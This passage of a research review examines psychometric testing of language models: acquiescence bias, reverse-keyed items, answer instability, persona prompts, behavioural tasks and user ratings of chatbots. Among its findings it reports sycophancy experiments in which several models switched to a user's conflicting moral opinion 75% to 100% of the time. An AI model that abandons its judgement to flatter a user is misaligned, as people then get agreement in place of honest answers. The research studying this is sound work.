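Under the response model, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this share is 84% for the models and 9% for people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% for the models and from 9% to 16% for people. Without the five models that never varied their answers, the range for models would be about 78% to 87%.

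### How much of the bias reaches a score

A reader could easily take these percentages for the share of a personality score that is spurious, but they apply to scores only when a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items. Otherwise, some of the bias cancels out. If p is the share of items that are reverse-keyed, the response model gives an expected score of:

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so p is 0.45 and only a tenth of the bias remains in the score. With the same answers on this scale, P would score 3.3, close to the trait estimate of 3.2. If bias makes up 84% of the systematic variance, it accounts for only about 5% of the systematic differences in scores on this scale, compared with 84% on a scale without reverse-keyed items.

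Published profiles are therefore most doubtful when they come from questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items. In a nearly balanced questionnaire such as the IPIP-NEO, most of the bias cancels out, but the models then hardly differ in the trait being measured.

Small differences between models' scores could mean that models have no traits, or that they all have similar levels of each trait. If a team of receptionists were all equally cheerful, a good questionnaire would correctly find little difference in their extraversion. Meyer and colleagues found that most models' trait estimates were near the midpoint, which doesn't suggest a pronounced shared personality. However, many of the models they tested were small, and other studies have found that larger models score well away from the midpoint.

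### Keying and apparent consistency

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. With the five IPIP-NEO scales, this made 29 instruments. Keying also applies to tasks in which respondents choose between two lotteries, because someone who likes risk chooses the riskier lottery whether it is labelled A or B, while someone with a bias towards the letter B chooses B in both cases.

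Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' internal consistency, measured as the average correlation between items after reverse scoring. For people, the correlation was −0.41. When an instrument had few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which is usually considered good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task.

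The response model predicts this pattern if bias drives the answers. Bias makes items with the same keying correlate positively and, after reverse scoring, items with opposite keying correlate negatively. A ten-item scale without reverse-keyed items has 45 pairs, all with the same keying. If five of the items are reverse-keyed, 20 pairs have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so bias alone produces a slightly negative average correlation. People's answers remain consistent on balanced scales because people respond to the content of the items.

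The researchers tested several other explanations. They varied whether the open models saw earlier items, how they extracted the answers, and the order of the answer options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. They also tested whether misunderstood negation explained the result, since many reverse-keyed items contain a "not" and language models often handle negation badly. Leaving out the negated items hardly changed the correlations on the IPIP-NEO.

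The cause of the bias is unclear. Sühr and colleagues suspected training on human feedback, which could explain why some of the 56 models agreed too much, but not why others disagreed too much.

### Larger and proprietary models

Among the open models, larger ones had only slightly less bias. The correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was never statistically significant.

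The proprietary models were less biased than the open models, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. The median proprietary model was no more biased than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues also averaged the absolute bias over all instruments with enough items of both kinds, and got 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person. The human figure understates the bias of individuals, because in an average one person's tendency to agree cancels another's tendency to disagree. Comparing models with individual people is fairer, and the proprietary models are then within the ordinary human range on at least two traits.

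The evidence that profiles are largely an artifact is therefore strongest for open models of up to 70 billion parameters. F and R were also positively correlated in proprietary models, but more weakly, and the researchers treat these results as descriptive because the group contains only ten models.

### Small differences and merged traits

Four months after their position paper on the six characteristics of personality, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, reported an experiment with 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, which is whether a questionnaire's items suit what it is supposed to measure. They found that the original items, written for people, were not good enough for language models, but that adapted items could be. They then gave all the models the questionnaire that did best.

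Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. This is compatible with the bias shares of 81% to 90%, which describe the source of those differences, not their size. The two results suggest that models differ little in their scores on Big Five questionnaires, and that much of the difference in their raw answers is unrelated to the traits.

The questionnaire also failed to separate the Big Five traits. Scores on four of them correlated at 0.92 or higher, whereas in people the five traits correlate only weakly. Five scores for such a model therefore contain little more information than two would.

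Zierahn and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on socially desirable traits than the base versions of the same models. This may help explain why the traits merged. If training moves some models further than others towards being kind, organised and calm, those traits will be correlated across models.

Reverse-keyed items can't remove the effect of social desirability. A model trained to sound calm agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", as a calm person would. Meyer and colleagues point out that their equations count social desirability as part of the trait, so even the small share of variation they attribute to traits may partly reflect how desirable a model's answers are.

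Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a similar overlap between questionnaires on very different subjects. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion, empathy, well-being and other topics, and summarised each model's answers to each questionnaire in one score. They then calculated components, which are weighted combinations of the scores that capture as much of the variance between models as possible. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%.

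To find out what this component was, the researchers had three psychology students rate the items without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end of the component agreed more with statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end agreed more with socially desirable statements. When asked to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less, and the items on which disagreement fell most included some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A low empathy score may therefore partly mean that a model avoids claiming feelings of its own.

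The six properties that the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component. A general tendency to agree could account for some of the rest. The researchers based each questionnaire's score on the main pattern in the models' answers, not on the published scoring key, and that pattern could include a response bias.

Two models from the same company's product line can score far apart on this component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models. The highest score was 8.05.

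### Reordered and reworded questions

A trait score should also stay about the same when the questions are reordered or reworded. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI-26), using the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They list 29 models and used 23 of them in the comparisons of ordering, wording and conversation history. Only four of those 23 had more than 50 billion parameters.

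For the ordering test, the researchers asked each model the questions one by one in 250 random orders, with a single conversation per order. They chose settings that minimise randomness, so differences between runs came from the order. The standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question was lower in larger models, but exceeded 0.3 even in those with more than 400 billion parameters.

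"Instability" is a strong word for a standard deviation of 0.3, which is what a model has if it answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth. If the changes in different items were unrelated, they would partly cancel out in a trait score, and the average of eight such items would have a standard deviation of only about 0.11. People also change some of their answers when they retake a questionnaire. Still, a researcher should not compare two models using one run each, especially if the difference between them is small.

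The researchers tested rewording with 100 paraphrases of each question. Compared with reordering alone, paraphrasing made the answers of the four largest models significantly more variable, but had no significant effect on the other 19. Larger models may be steadier partly because they respond consistently to familiar sentences. The larger models also gave more extreme answers in the desirable direction, and answers near the end of the scale have less room to vary.

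The researchers also replaced items that don't suit a language model. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied just as much with the new items, so unsuitable content was not the main reason for the variation. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers more variable, because their justifications and conclusions differed between runs.

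Keeping the questionnaire's earlier questions and answers in context made the answers of the four largest models more consistent and those of the 19 smaller models much less so. The large models may be matching their new answers to their earlier ones, which would make them look more consistent within one conversation without making them more consistent between conversations.

Personas also had mixed effects. Tosato and colleagues compared the default assistant with a Buddhist monk, a teacher and two characters based on the diagnostic criteria for antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia. The monk's answers varied significantly less than the assistant's, and those of the character with schizophrenia varied significantly more. They interpret greater variability as a possible sign of misalignment, but the criteria for schizophrenia include disorganised speech, so erratic answers may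 be part of playing the character well.

These results do not support a general claim that personas stabilise or destabilise a model. They also show that the default assistant persona is not a neutral baseline, since a model can answer more consistently when assigned the persona of a monk.

### Profiles that repeat

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found that models can repeatedly give recognisable answers. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, with 157 items in all, on personality, moral views, attitudes to social hierarchy and related subjects. Each model was instructed to answer as an AI system and completed the set five times in English and five times in Chinese.

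Repeated profiles of the same model were much more alike than profiles of different models. The researchers trained classifiers on four of the five repetitions and had them identify the models in the fifth. The classifiers were right about 81% to 83% of the time using the answers alone, compared with 11% for guessing. Adding information about which items a model had left unanswered raised the best result to about 84%. Classifiers trained on one language correctly identified up to 78% of the profiles in the other.

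This is strong evidence that models don't fill in questionnaires at random. But it doesn't show that the profiles consist of traits. The study used the same items in the same order every time, so a stable response bias would also have produced consistent results.

If one model answered 4 to every statement and another answered 2, each model's profile would be the same in every repetition, and a classifier would never confuse the two, even if the questionnaire were translated into Chinese. But neither model's answers would contain any information about extraversion, because each would give the same answer to "I am talkative" and "I am quiet".

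The real biases seem stable enough for this. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias had a fairly constant direction and size, especially within one questionnaire, but was less constant between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

Which questions a model refuses can also identify it. In Shao and colleagues' study, a question counted as unanswered if the model gave no valid answer after five attempts. The share of unanswered questions ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Classifiers given only the pattern of unanswered questions identified the model about 67% to 78% of the time. A pattern of refusals is a real and useful characteristic of a product, but it is not a Big Five trait.

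Most of the models scored high on conscientiousness and emotional stability and low on the wish for social dominance. This shows that their answers depended on the content of the questions, so bias can't explain everything in these profiles. But the models mostly shared this pattern, so the classifiers must have told them apart by their departures from it. The study doesn't show how much of those departures came from traits and how much from bias.

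*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives another example of repeatable scores that are hard to interpret as traits. Its test items are about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, and their scores in different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. But the test's two kinds of items, direct statements and short scenarios with four options, ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's rank on a characteristic such as caution therefore depended on the format of the question.

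Other methods have found differences between models that a response bias can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on properties such as how exciting, concrete or moral they are. For each property, the researchers divided the variation in ratings into four parts:

- agreement between models about a word
- a model's general tendency to rate high or low, which is its bias
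- a model's own deviations on particular words
- random variation between repeated ratings

The deviations on particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it is associated with a gender. A model's deviations on one property were easier to predict from its own deviations on the others than from those of other models. Wulff is also one of the researchers who found that questionnaire profiles are mostly bias. The two results are compatible, because models can differ consistently in how they judge particular things without differing in a broad trait such as extraversion. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences affect what models do in other tasks.

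### The same analysis with personas

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each model only in its default state. They consider this state the most relevant to how models are actually used, but they call it an open question what should count as an individual. The default state is less informative about the many products that give the underlying model a persona.

No published study appears to have calculated trait and bias in this way for models with assigned personas. Earlier results suggest that in large models trained to follow instructions, the equations would probably attribute most of the variation between personas to the trait. On a questionnaire as nearly balanced as the IPIP-NEO, a response bias alone can't produce a Cronbach's alpha above about 0.6, even without random error. The best models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested with personas had alphas of at least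 0.95, so their answers must have depended on the content of the items. The base models with some negative alphas behaved much more like respondents with a bias and no trait.

Sühr and colleagues found poor separation of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items with personas. This suggests the opposite, so the outcome may depend a good deal on the model.

A large trait share between personas would also leave the model's own bias unmeasured. Suppose a model adds half a point to every answer, whichever persona it plays. F and R both rise by 0.5, so the correlation between them doesn't change and the bias share looks small. To detect the bias, researchers would have to average the bias estimates over all the personas and check how far that average is from zero.

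In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models' self-reports agreed better between separate conversations when the prompts contained detailed personas than when only the settings and general instructions varied. This is to be expected if the persona supplies the content of the answers, since the model reads the same description at the start of each conversation.

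To separate a model's own traits from those of its persona, a study would have to give the same personas to many models and use balanced questionnaires in several wordings. Some of the variation in answers would depend on the persona, whichever model played it. Differences between models that persisted across all personas would be the best candidates for a model's own personality, provided that they also shifted answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions.

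## Behavioural experiments: whether actions follow the persona

Even a perfectly balanced questionnaire only collects a chatbot's descriptions of itself. To find out whether a persona affects what the chatbot does, researchers have to give it a task, which is a harder test. A card game doesn't repeat the persona's trait words, as some questionnaire items do, so the model has to infer how its character would play. Behaviour also has more causes than self-report, since task instructions or habits from training can outweigh the persona. The social media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues collected fall somewhere between questionnaires and such tasks, because persona adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" also describe ways of writing.

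### Four tasks from psychology

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted four tasks that psychologists use with people. Kocielnik and colleagues used versions of the same tasks in a second study in June 2026.

| Behaviour | What the model does | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over; good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game | The number of cards |
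| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma that has no correct answer, then answers it again after reading a user's conflicting opinion | How often it switches to the user's view |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions, some of which mention invented things, and rates its confidence twice | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy and stays the same on review |
| Implicit bias | Pairs words for two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad" | How far the pairings follow stereotypes |

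These tasks are pared-down versions of the originals. In the card task, for example, the model reads the rules and replies with a single number from 0 to 32, without turning over any cards.

The prompt also includes an instruction to maximise points, so the task has a best answer. Suppose one of the 32 cards is bad and subtracts 250 points, while each good card adds 10. A player who plans to turn over n cards has an expected score of n(65 − 5n)/32 points, which is highest for 6 or 7 cards. A model that can do this calculation has a reason to answer 6 or 7 whether its persona is cautious or reckless. If a persona makes no difference in this task, the model may have ignored its character, or it may have followed the instruction to maximise points.

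### Base and tuned models

Before testing behaviour, Han and colleagues compared the self-reports of six small base models with those of the same models after training to follow instructions. The models answered the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three general prompts and three temperature settings.

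In self-reports, the tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than the base models, but did not differ significantly in extraversion or conscientiousness. Their Big Five answers also varied about 40% less. In the tuned models, self-regulation scores fell with neuroticism and rose with the other four traits, mostly as they do in people. In the base models, self-regulation was clearly related only to conscientiousness and agreeableness.

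Han and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning consolidates a model's personality profile. But Zierahn and colleagues found that tuned models shift towards socially desirable scores, which could produce the same pattern. Behaviour can help distinguish between these explanations, because a model that only describes itself favourably may not act that way.

### Self-reports and behaviour in the default persona

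The behavioural part of the study used twelve tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Han and colleagues used research on people to predict how each trait should relate to each task. For example, extraverts should turn over more cards and conscientious people fewer. The researchers then checked, within each model, whether higher self-reported trait scores went with the predicted behaviour.

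About 24% of these links were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the self-reports and the behaviour were not wholly unrelated. But only 52% of the significant links were in the direction found in people, and guessing would get the direction right 50% of the time. The self-reports were therefore almost useless for predicting behaviour from what is known about people.

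Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, statistically significant or not, 64% were in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's figure was clearly above chance, and one such result among twelve models could be luck.

However, the design makes a link hard to find. Studies of people compare individuals who differ greatly in extraversion, while Han and colleagues compared each model with itself under slightly different settings. This is like testing whether extraverts take more risks by questioning one person 27 times in an afternoon. The answers will vary a little, but not because the person's extraversion has changed. Personas should provide a better test because they produce much larger differences in self-reports.

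### An agreeable persona and a self-controlled one

Han and colleagues gave the twelve models an agreeable persona and tested them for sycophancy, then gave them a self-controlled persona and tested them on the card task. They wrote each persona in three styles taken from earlier studies. To measure a persona's effect, they calculated how well a model's scores predicted whether the persona was in the prompt.

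The agreeable persona was easy to detect from the questionnaire. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (coefficient 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67).

Across the three styles, the agreeable persona's coefficient ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. The highest sycophancy figure was statistically significant, so the persona affected behaviour in at least one style, though far less than it affected self-reports. The self-controlled persona raised self-reported self-regulation, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9, but had no significant effect on the number of cards in any style.

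This is direct evidence that a persona can change a model's description of itself much more than its actions. However, it covers only two behaviours, which the researchers chose because the expected links had been weak or missing in the default persona. The prediction about sycophancy is also debatable, because an agreeable person may still refuse to change a moral judgement when someone disagrees.

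### Broad traits and single acts

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the team behind the first study, raise this objection to their own earlier work. They note that correlations between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20 in people, so the Big Five's failure to predict one card game might not be unique to language models.

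They therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which holds that people's intentions predict their actions. Intentions depend on people's attitudes, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. A Big Five questionnaire might ask whether someone is cautious, while an intention question asks about one specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent intends to "flip cards carefully" in this card game. In people, the correlation between intentions and behaviour is about 0.47.

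Eleven models answered both kinds of question and did all four tasks. In the first comparison, the questions and the task were in the same conversation, and only the temperature, random seed and general prompt varied. The best Big Five correlations were 0.06 to 0.07 for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. The correlations for the behaviour-specific questions were much higher (first column of figures below). The honesty row uses the attitude questions, and the other rows use the intention questions.

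| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

This partly answers the objection, because it shows that a model's self-reports can predict its behaviour when the questions are specific enough. Unreliable answers alone do not explain the poor results for the Big Five. The four traits compared had average alphas of 0.61 to 0.72 in this condition, low enough to weaken a correlation but not to erase it.

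Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task in a single model, only three were significant, and one of those was in the expected direction, which is about what chance would produce. But the averages are too imprecise to rule out a weak link. The average correlation between neuroticism and risk-taking, for instance, was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.15. If the true correlation in people is often 0.10 or 0.15, the models might not be very different, so these results do not show that the Big Five predict behaviour worse in models than in people.

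The specific questions may also have had a second advantage, because they contrasted opposite policies and the Big Five items did not. Each set asked about one of two opposite policies, such as playing to avoid losses or playing for gains, and the correlations combine both. A model that prefers one policy and acts on it therefore raises the correlation, even if its answers never vary between settings.

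The negative correlations for implicit bias may have a similar origin. Kocielnik and colleagues compare them to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. A simpler explanation is that the models endorsed sorting words without bias but gave stereotyped answers anyway. Together, these two tendencies would produce a negative correlation without any extra effort to suppress the bias.

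A fuller answer to the objection would follow Epstein and compare broad traits with averages of many acts. If a trait correlates r with each act, and the acts correlate c with each other, its correlation with the average of n acts is:

correlation with average = r × √(n / [1 + (n − 1) × c])

If r is 0.20 and c is 0.10, the correlation rises from 0.20 for one act to 0.53 for the average of twenty. The acts would have to differ but all express the trait, such as speaking up in a meeting and starting a conversation on a train. Neither study combined its tasks in this way, so both could have missed a broad tendency that shows only weakly in each task.

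### When the questionnaire becomes an instruction

The good results for specific questions depended partly on asking the questions and giving the task in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy disappeared, but the correlation for honesty fell only slightly.

The models' self-reports about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Although nobody had told the models to follow the questionnaire, its questions about relying on independent judgement worked as an instruction, and after answering them the models almost never gave in to the user. In a new conversation without those questions, several of the same models gave in 75% to 100% of the time.

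A prompt about sycophancy can thus change it a great deal. An instruction to be agreeable is much less specific, which may be one reason Han and colleagues' agreeable persona had so little effect. The effect of specific prompts also means that a researcher who gives a chatbot a questionnaire and a task in the same conversation may create the match between answers and behaviour that the study is meant to measure.

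Only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive correlation between separate conversations. Averaged over the tasks, it fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen3 235B, the only model that had done clearly better than chance in the earlier study, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

### Thirty personas

Small changes in temperature and wording don't give a model a particular character to maintain, so the link might return if each conversation had a clear persona. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with 30 persona descriptions that differed in demographic details, occupation and personality. They kept the temperature low so that most of the variation came from the persona.

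The steadier self-reports mentioned earlier appeared in 75% of model-task combinations, and the average correlation between conversations rose by 0.14. However, the nine models that had no positive link between conversations still had none. The two models that had one kept it, but their correlations fell by 0.25 and 0.15.

Only some of the nine models had a positive link to "restore". Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had negative average correlations even in the same conversation. For models that did have a positive link, such as Qwen3 235B, the result is stronger evidence that a model can describe a character consistently without behaving accordingly.

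The persona comparison used only the behaviour-specific questions, so it does not show whether personas with higher Big Five scores behave differently from those with lower ones. That comparison would be closer to how people use personality tests. The 30 descriptions were also general. A model can infer from a character's occupation that the character intends to play carefully, but it has to make that inference again when it plays, and may reach a different conclusion.

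### Questions about what chatbots do

Another objection is that the Big Five describe differences between people, and models may differ in other ways. Contreras addressed this with the questionnaire about chatbot habits. Factor analysis of the answers from the 25 models, none with an assigned persona, gave five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

This study compared different models, so it did not depend on small fluctuations within one model. Each model also wrote five replies to each of 20 ordinary prompts. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

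The models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings correlated 0.51 with ratings from language models, so they were not just noise. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other quality, yet their ratings of it correlated −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

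Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. With only 25 models, the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this link is uncertain. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12), but it predicted somewhat better how often a model offered further help (0.35).

On one scale, responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who used only language models as judges could miss the weak correlation with people's ratings and conclude that the self-reports were valid.

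Kocielnik and colleagues found that models with different self-reports also tended to behave differently, so they suggest that self-reports could still help developers choose between models. Contreras's results support this for verbosity at most. They also make it unlikely that self-reports and behaviour differ only because the traits were borrowed from human psychology. However, 20 prompts may not have given every habit enough chance to appear.

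### Scenario questions

Some tests replace self-description with a choice between actions. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a test called TRAIT from the BFI and the Short Dark Triad. They used GPT-4 and a database of everyday situations to expand 71 questionnaire items into 8,000 questions. In one question, a user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walks sociable instead of peaceful. The model has to choose among four pieces of advice:

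- start walking alone
- keep the walks sociable
- take up a new quiet, solitary hobby
- invite a new friend to a mindfulness class

The second and fourth options count as extraverted. Two psychology professionals judged whether options expressed a high or low level of a trait, and were right 97.5% of the time on a sample of 200 items.

Personas clearly changed the models' choices. Lee and colleagues told four models to be high or low in a trait and explained the trait to them. The average score was 85.2 on a scale where 100 means every choice fits the prompt. If the prompts had no effect, the average would have been 50, because any gain on the high prompts would be matched by a loss on the low ones. GPT-4 scored 95.2 and Llama-2-7B-chat scored 73.3. The models were harder to make neurotic (72.3) or psychopathic (79.8).

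The prompts also affected traits they did not name. When told to be low in agreeableness, GPT-3.5 chose the psychopathic options about 81% of the time and the manipulative ones 83% of the time. These traits are also related in people, but less strongly.

These results differ from those on sycophancy and card-flipping, probably because the options express the trait. A model with an extraverted persona can recognise that a sociable walk is the extraverted choice. This takes more understanding than rating "I am outgoing", but the model doesn't have to come up with the behaviour. The model is also giving advice, and a considerate extravert might tell this user to walk alone because the user wants peace.

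TRAIT also shows how much a model's choice depends on the situation. Lee and colleagues wrote five situations for each description of a trait and gave them to eight models with no assigned persona. For extraversion, the five answers split three to two in 53% of cases and were all the same in 14%. Coin flips would produce 63% and 6%. Answers for conscientiousness were steadier, splitting three to two in 19% of cases and all agreeing in 46%. As with people, even a stable average would be a poor guide to the choice in any one situation.

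The scenarios and questionnaires even give different results for the effect of tuning. Han and colleagues found that tuned models described themselves as more open than base models did. In TRAIT's scenarios, tuned models chose the open options 56% of the time, compared with 68% for base models. The studies used different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat self-reported openness as evidence of adventurous advice.

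### Police officers in difficult situations

In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested personas with situational judgement tests, which employers use to see how applicants would handle realistic problems at work. Experts wrote 20 scenarios for police officers, and a language model produced many variations of them. Each scenario had six reasonable responses, one for each trait in the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five.

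The personas were fictional police officers, each with demographic details, a life history and one of eight policing styles. Most of the results come from a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters. "Reciprocator" officers, who have a cooperative style, chose more agreeable responses, and the disengaged "Avoider" officers chose fewer extraverted ones. The scores were stable across five repeated runs, with agreement of at least 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

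However, the scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variation in choices, while average differences between personas accounted for only 3.8%. Much of the remaining 57.3% may come from personas responding differently to particular scenarios, as when an officer is gentle with victims but not with suspects. That would fit Mischel and Shoda's idea of a stable pattern across situations, but the published breakdown does not separate these differences from other sources of variation.

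The format also affects the scores, because every scenario has one option per trait and choosing the agreeable response means not choosing the conscientious one. An officer can therefore lose points for conscientiousness by becoming more agreeable. This may partly explain why the scores correlated only 0.25 to 0.35 with a HEXACO questionnaire. Yost and colleagues treat this as acceptable agreement, but it is well below the 0.60 that Serapio-García and colleagues required between two questionnaires.

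### Persona prompts and internal features

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, compared a persona prompt with a direct change to the model's internal activity. They separated this activity into many features and looked for ones that were active when a text described, for example, extraverted behaviour but not introverted behaviour. They then strengthened or reversed one feature for each trait while an eight-billion-parameter model answered TRAIT questions. The model had to write out its reasoning before choosing, so the researchers could also check that its answers still made sense.

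The table shows how often the model chose options expressing a high level of each trait.

| Trait | No change | Persona: high | Persona: low | Feature: strengthened | Feature: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 45% | 57% | 21% | 66% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 71% | 76% | 61% | 78% | 63% |
| Openness | 52% | 62% | 40% | 54% | 52% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 86% | 82% | 90% | 83% |
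| Neuroticism | 21% | 22% | 13% | 44% | 10% |

The persona prompt changed choices substantially for extraversion and openness, and more modestly for agreeableness. It did not increase conscientious or neurotic choices. The model already chose the conscientious option 87% of the time, which left little room for an increase. This doesn't explain the result for neuroticism. Strengthening a feature doubled the neurotic choices, so the model could make more of them than it did with the persona prompt.

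Zhang and colleagues also changed the same features during a wider set of social tasks. Strengthening the extraversion feature improved the model's scores for expressing oneself and taking another person's perspective, but lowered them for managing details. They consider such trade-offs consistent with studies of people, although the tasks cover so many abilities that some results are likely to match by chance. They did not repeat these tasks with the persona prompt. The results therefore show that changing a model's internal activity can affect its social behaviour, but not that describing a character has the same effect.

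## Rating studies: the personality that observers see in conversation

Users form an impression of a chatbot's character from its replies, since they don't see its questionnaire answers or its moves in a card game. In an observer rating, someone records that impression by talking with the chatbot or reading a conversation, then filling in a personality questionnaire about the chatbot. If a developer wants students to find a tutoring chatbot patient, students' ratings of its patience are the most direct evidence available.

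Psychologists collect similar ratings of people from their friends, relatives and colleagues. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) summarises research in which such ratings often predicted performance at school and work better than self-ratings did. Family and friends were the most accurate, and strangers found it especially hard to judge agreeableness and emotional stability. A chatbot's rater is usually a stranger who has seen it do one task for ten minutes. The rating is therefore good evidence of the impression the chatbot makes, but much weaker evidence of a trait.

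### Five hundred chatbots and five hundred users

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, compared chatbots' self-reports with users' impressions of them. For each Big Five trait, they drew twenty sets of five adjectives, ten sets from the high end and ten from the low end, and put "extremely" before each adjective. They paired each set with each of five jobs: interviewing a job candidate, helping with problems in public service, giving social support, planning a trip and teaching a topic. This produced 500 chatbots, all running on GPT-4o.

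Each chatbot answered three Big Five questionnaires, with 15, 60 and 120 items. The researchers also recruited 500 people online. Each person did one task with one chatbot, then rated the chatbot's personality on the 15-item questionnaire and filled in another questionnaire about the experience. The conversations averaged eight or nine turns.

The chatbots' self-reports were consistent across questionnaires, with average correlations of 0.85 to 0.88, but they matched users' impressions much less well. The first two columns of figures below give the difference in score between chatbots with high and low settings for a trait, on a five-point scale and averaged over the five tasks.

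| Trait | Difference in self-reports | Difference in users' ratings | Correlation of self-reports with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.56 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.68 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 3.65 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 3.37 | 2.42 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 3.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

Users easily noticed whether a chatbot was kind or unkind. The other settings had much smaller effects on their ratings. In the social support task, users rated chatbots with high and low conscientiousness almost equally, at 3.93 and 3.97. Chatbots with high neuroticism rated their own neuroticism at 4.87 on average, but users rated it at 2.76, below the midpoint. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model may suppress anxious behaviour during a task, even when prompted to show it.

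The correlations in the last column average 0.32. The researchers describe them as weak, but a meta-analysis they cite found an average correlation of 0.36 between people's self-reports and other people's ratings of them. The correlations probably also include chatbots whose prompts did not mention the trait, since the self-reports vary less than they would if every chatbot had an extreme setting.

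Another reason for low correlations is that each chatbot had only one rater. Contreras found that people rating the same chatbot replies agreed only modestly, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.43. If Zou and colleagues' ratings were about as reliable, even a perfect self-report would correlate with them at only 0.42 to 0.66, the square roots of those coefficients. The differences between high and low settings are better evidence, because averaging over 50 users cancels out most of the individual noise. Users may also avoid the ends of a rating scale, though they used much of it for agreeableness.

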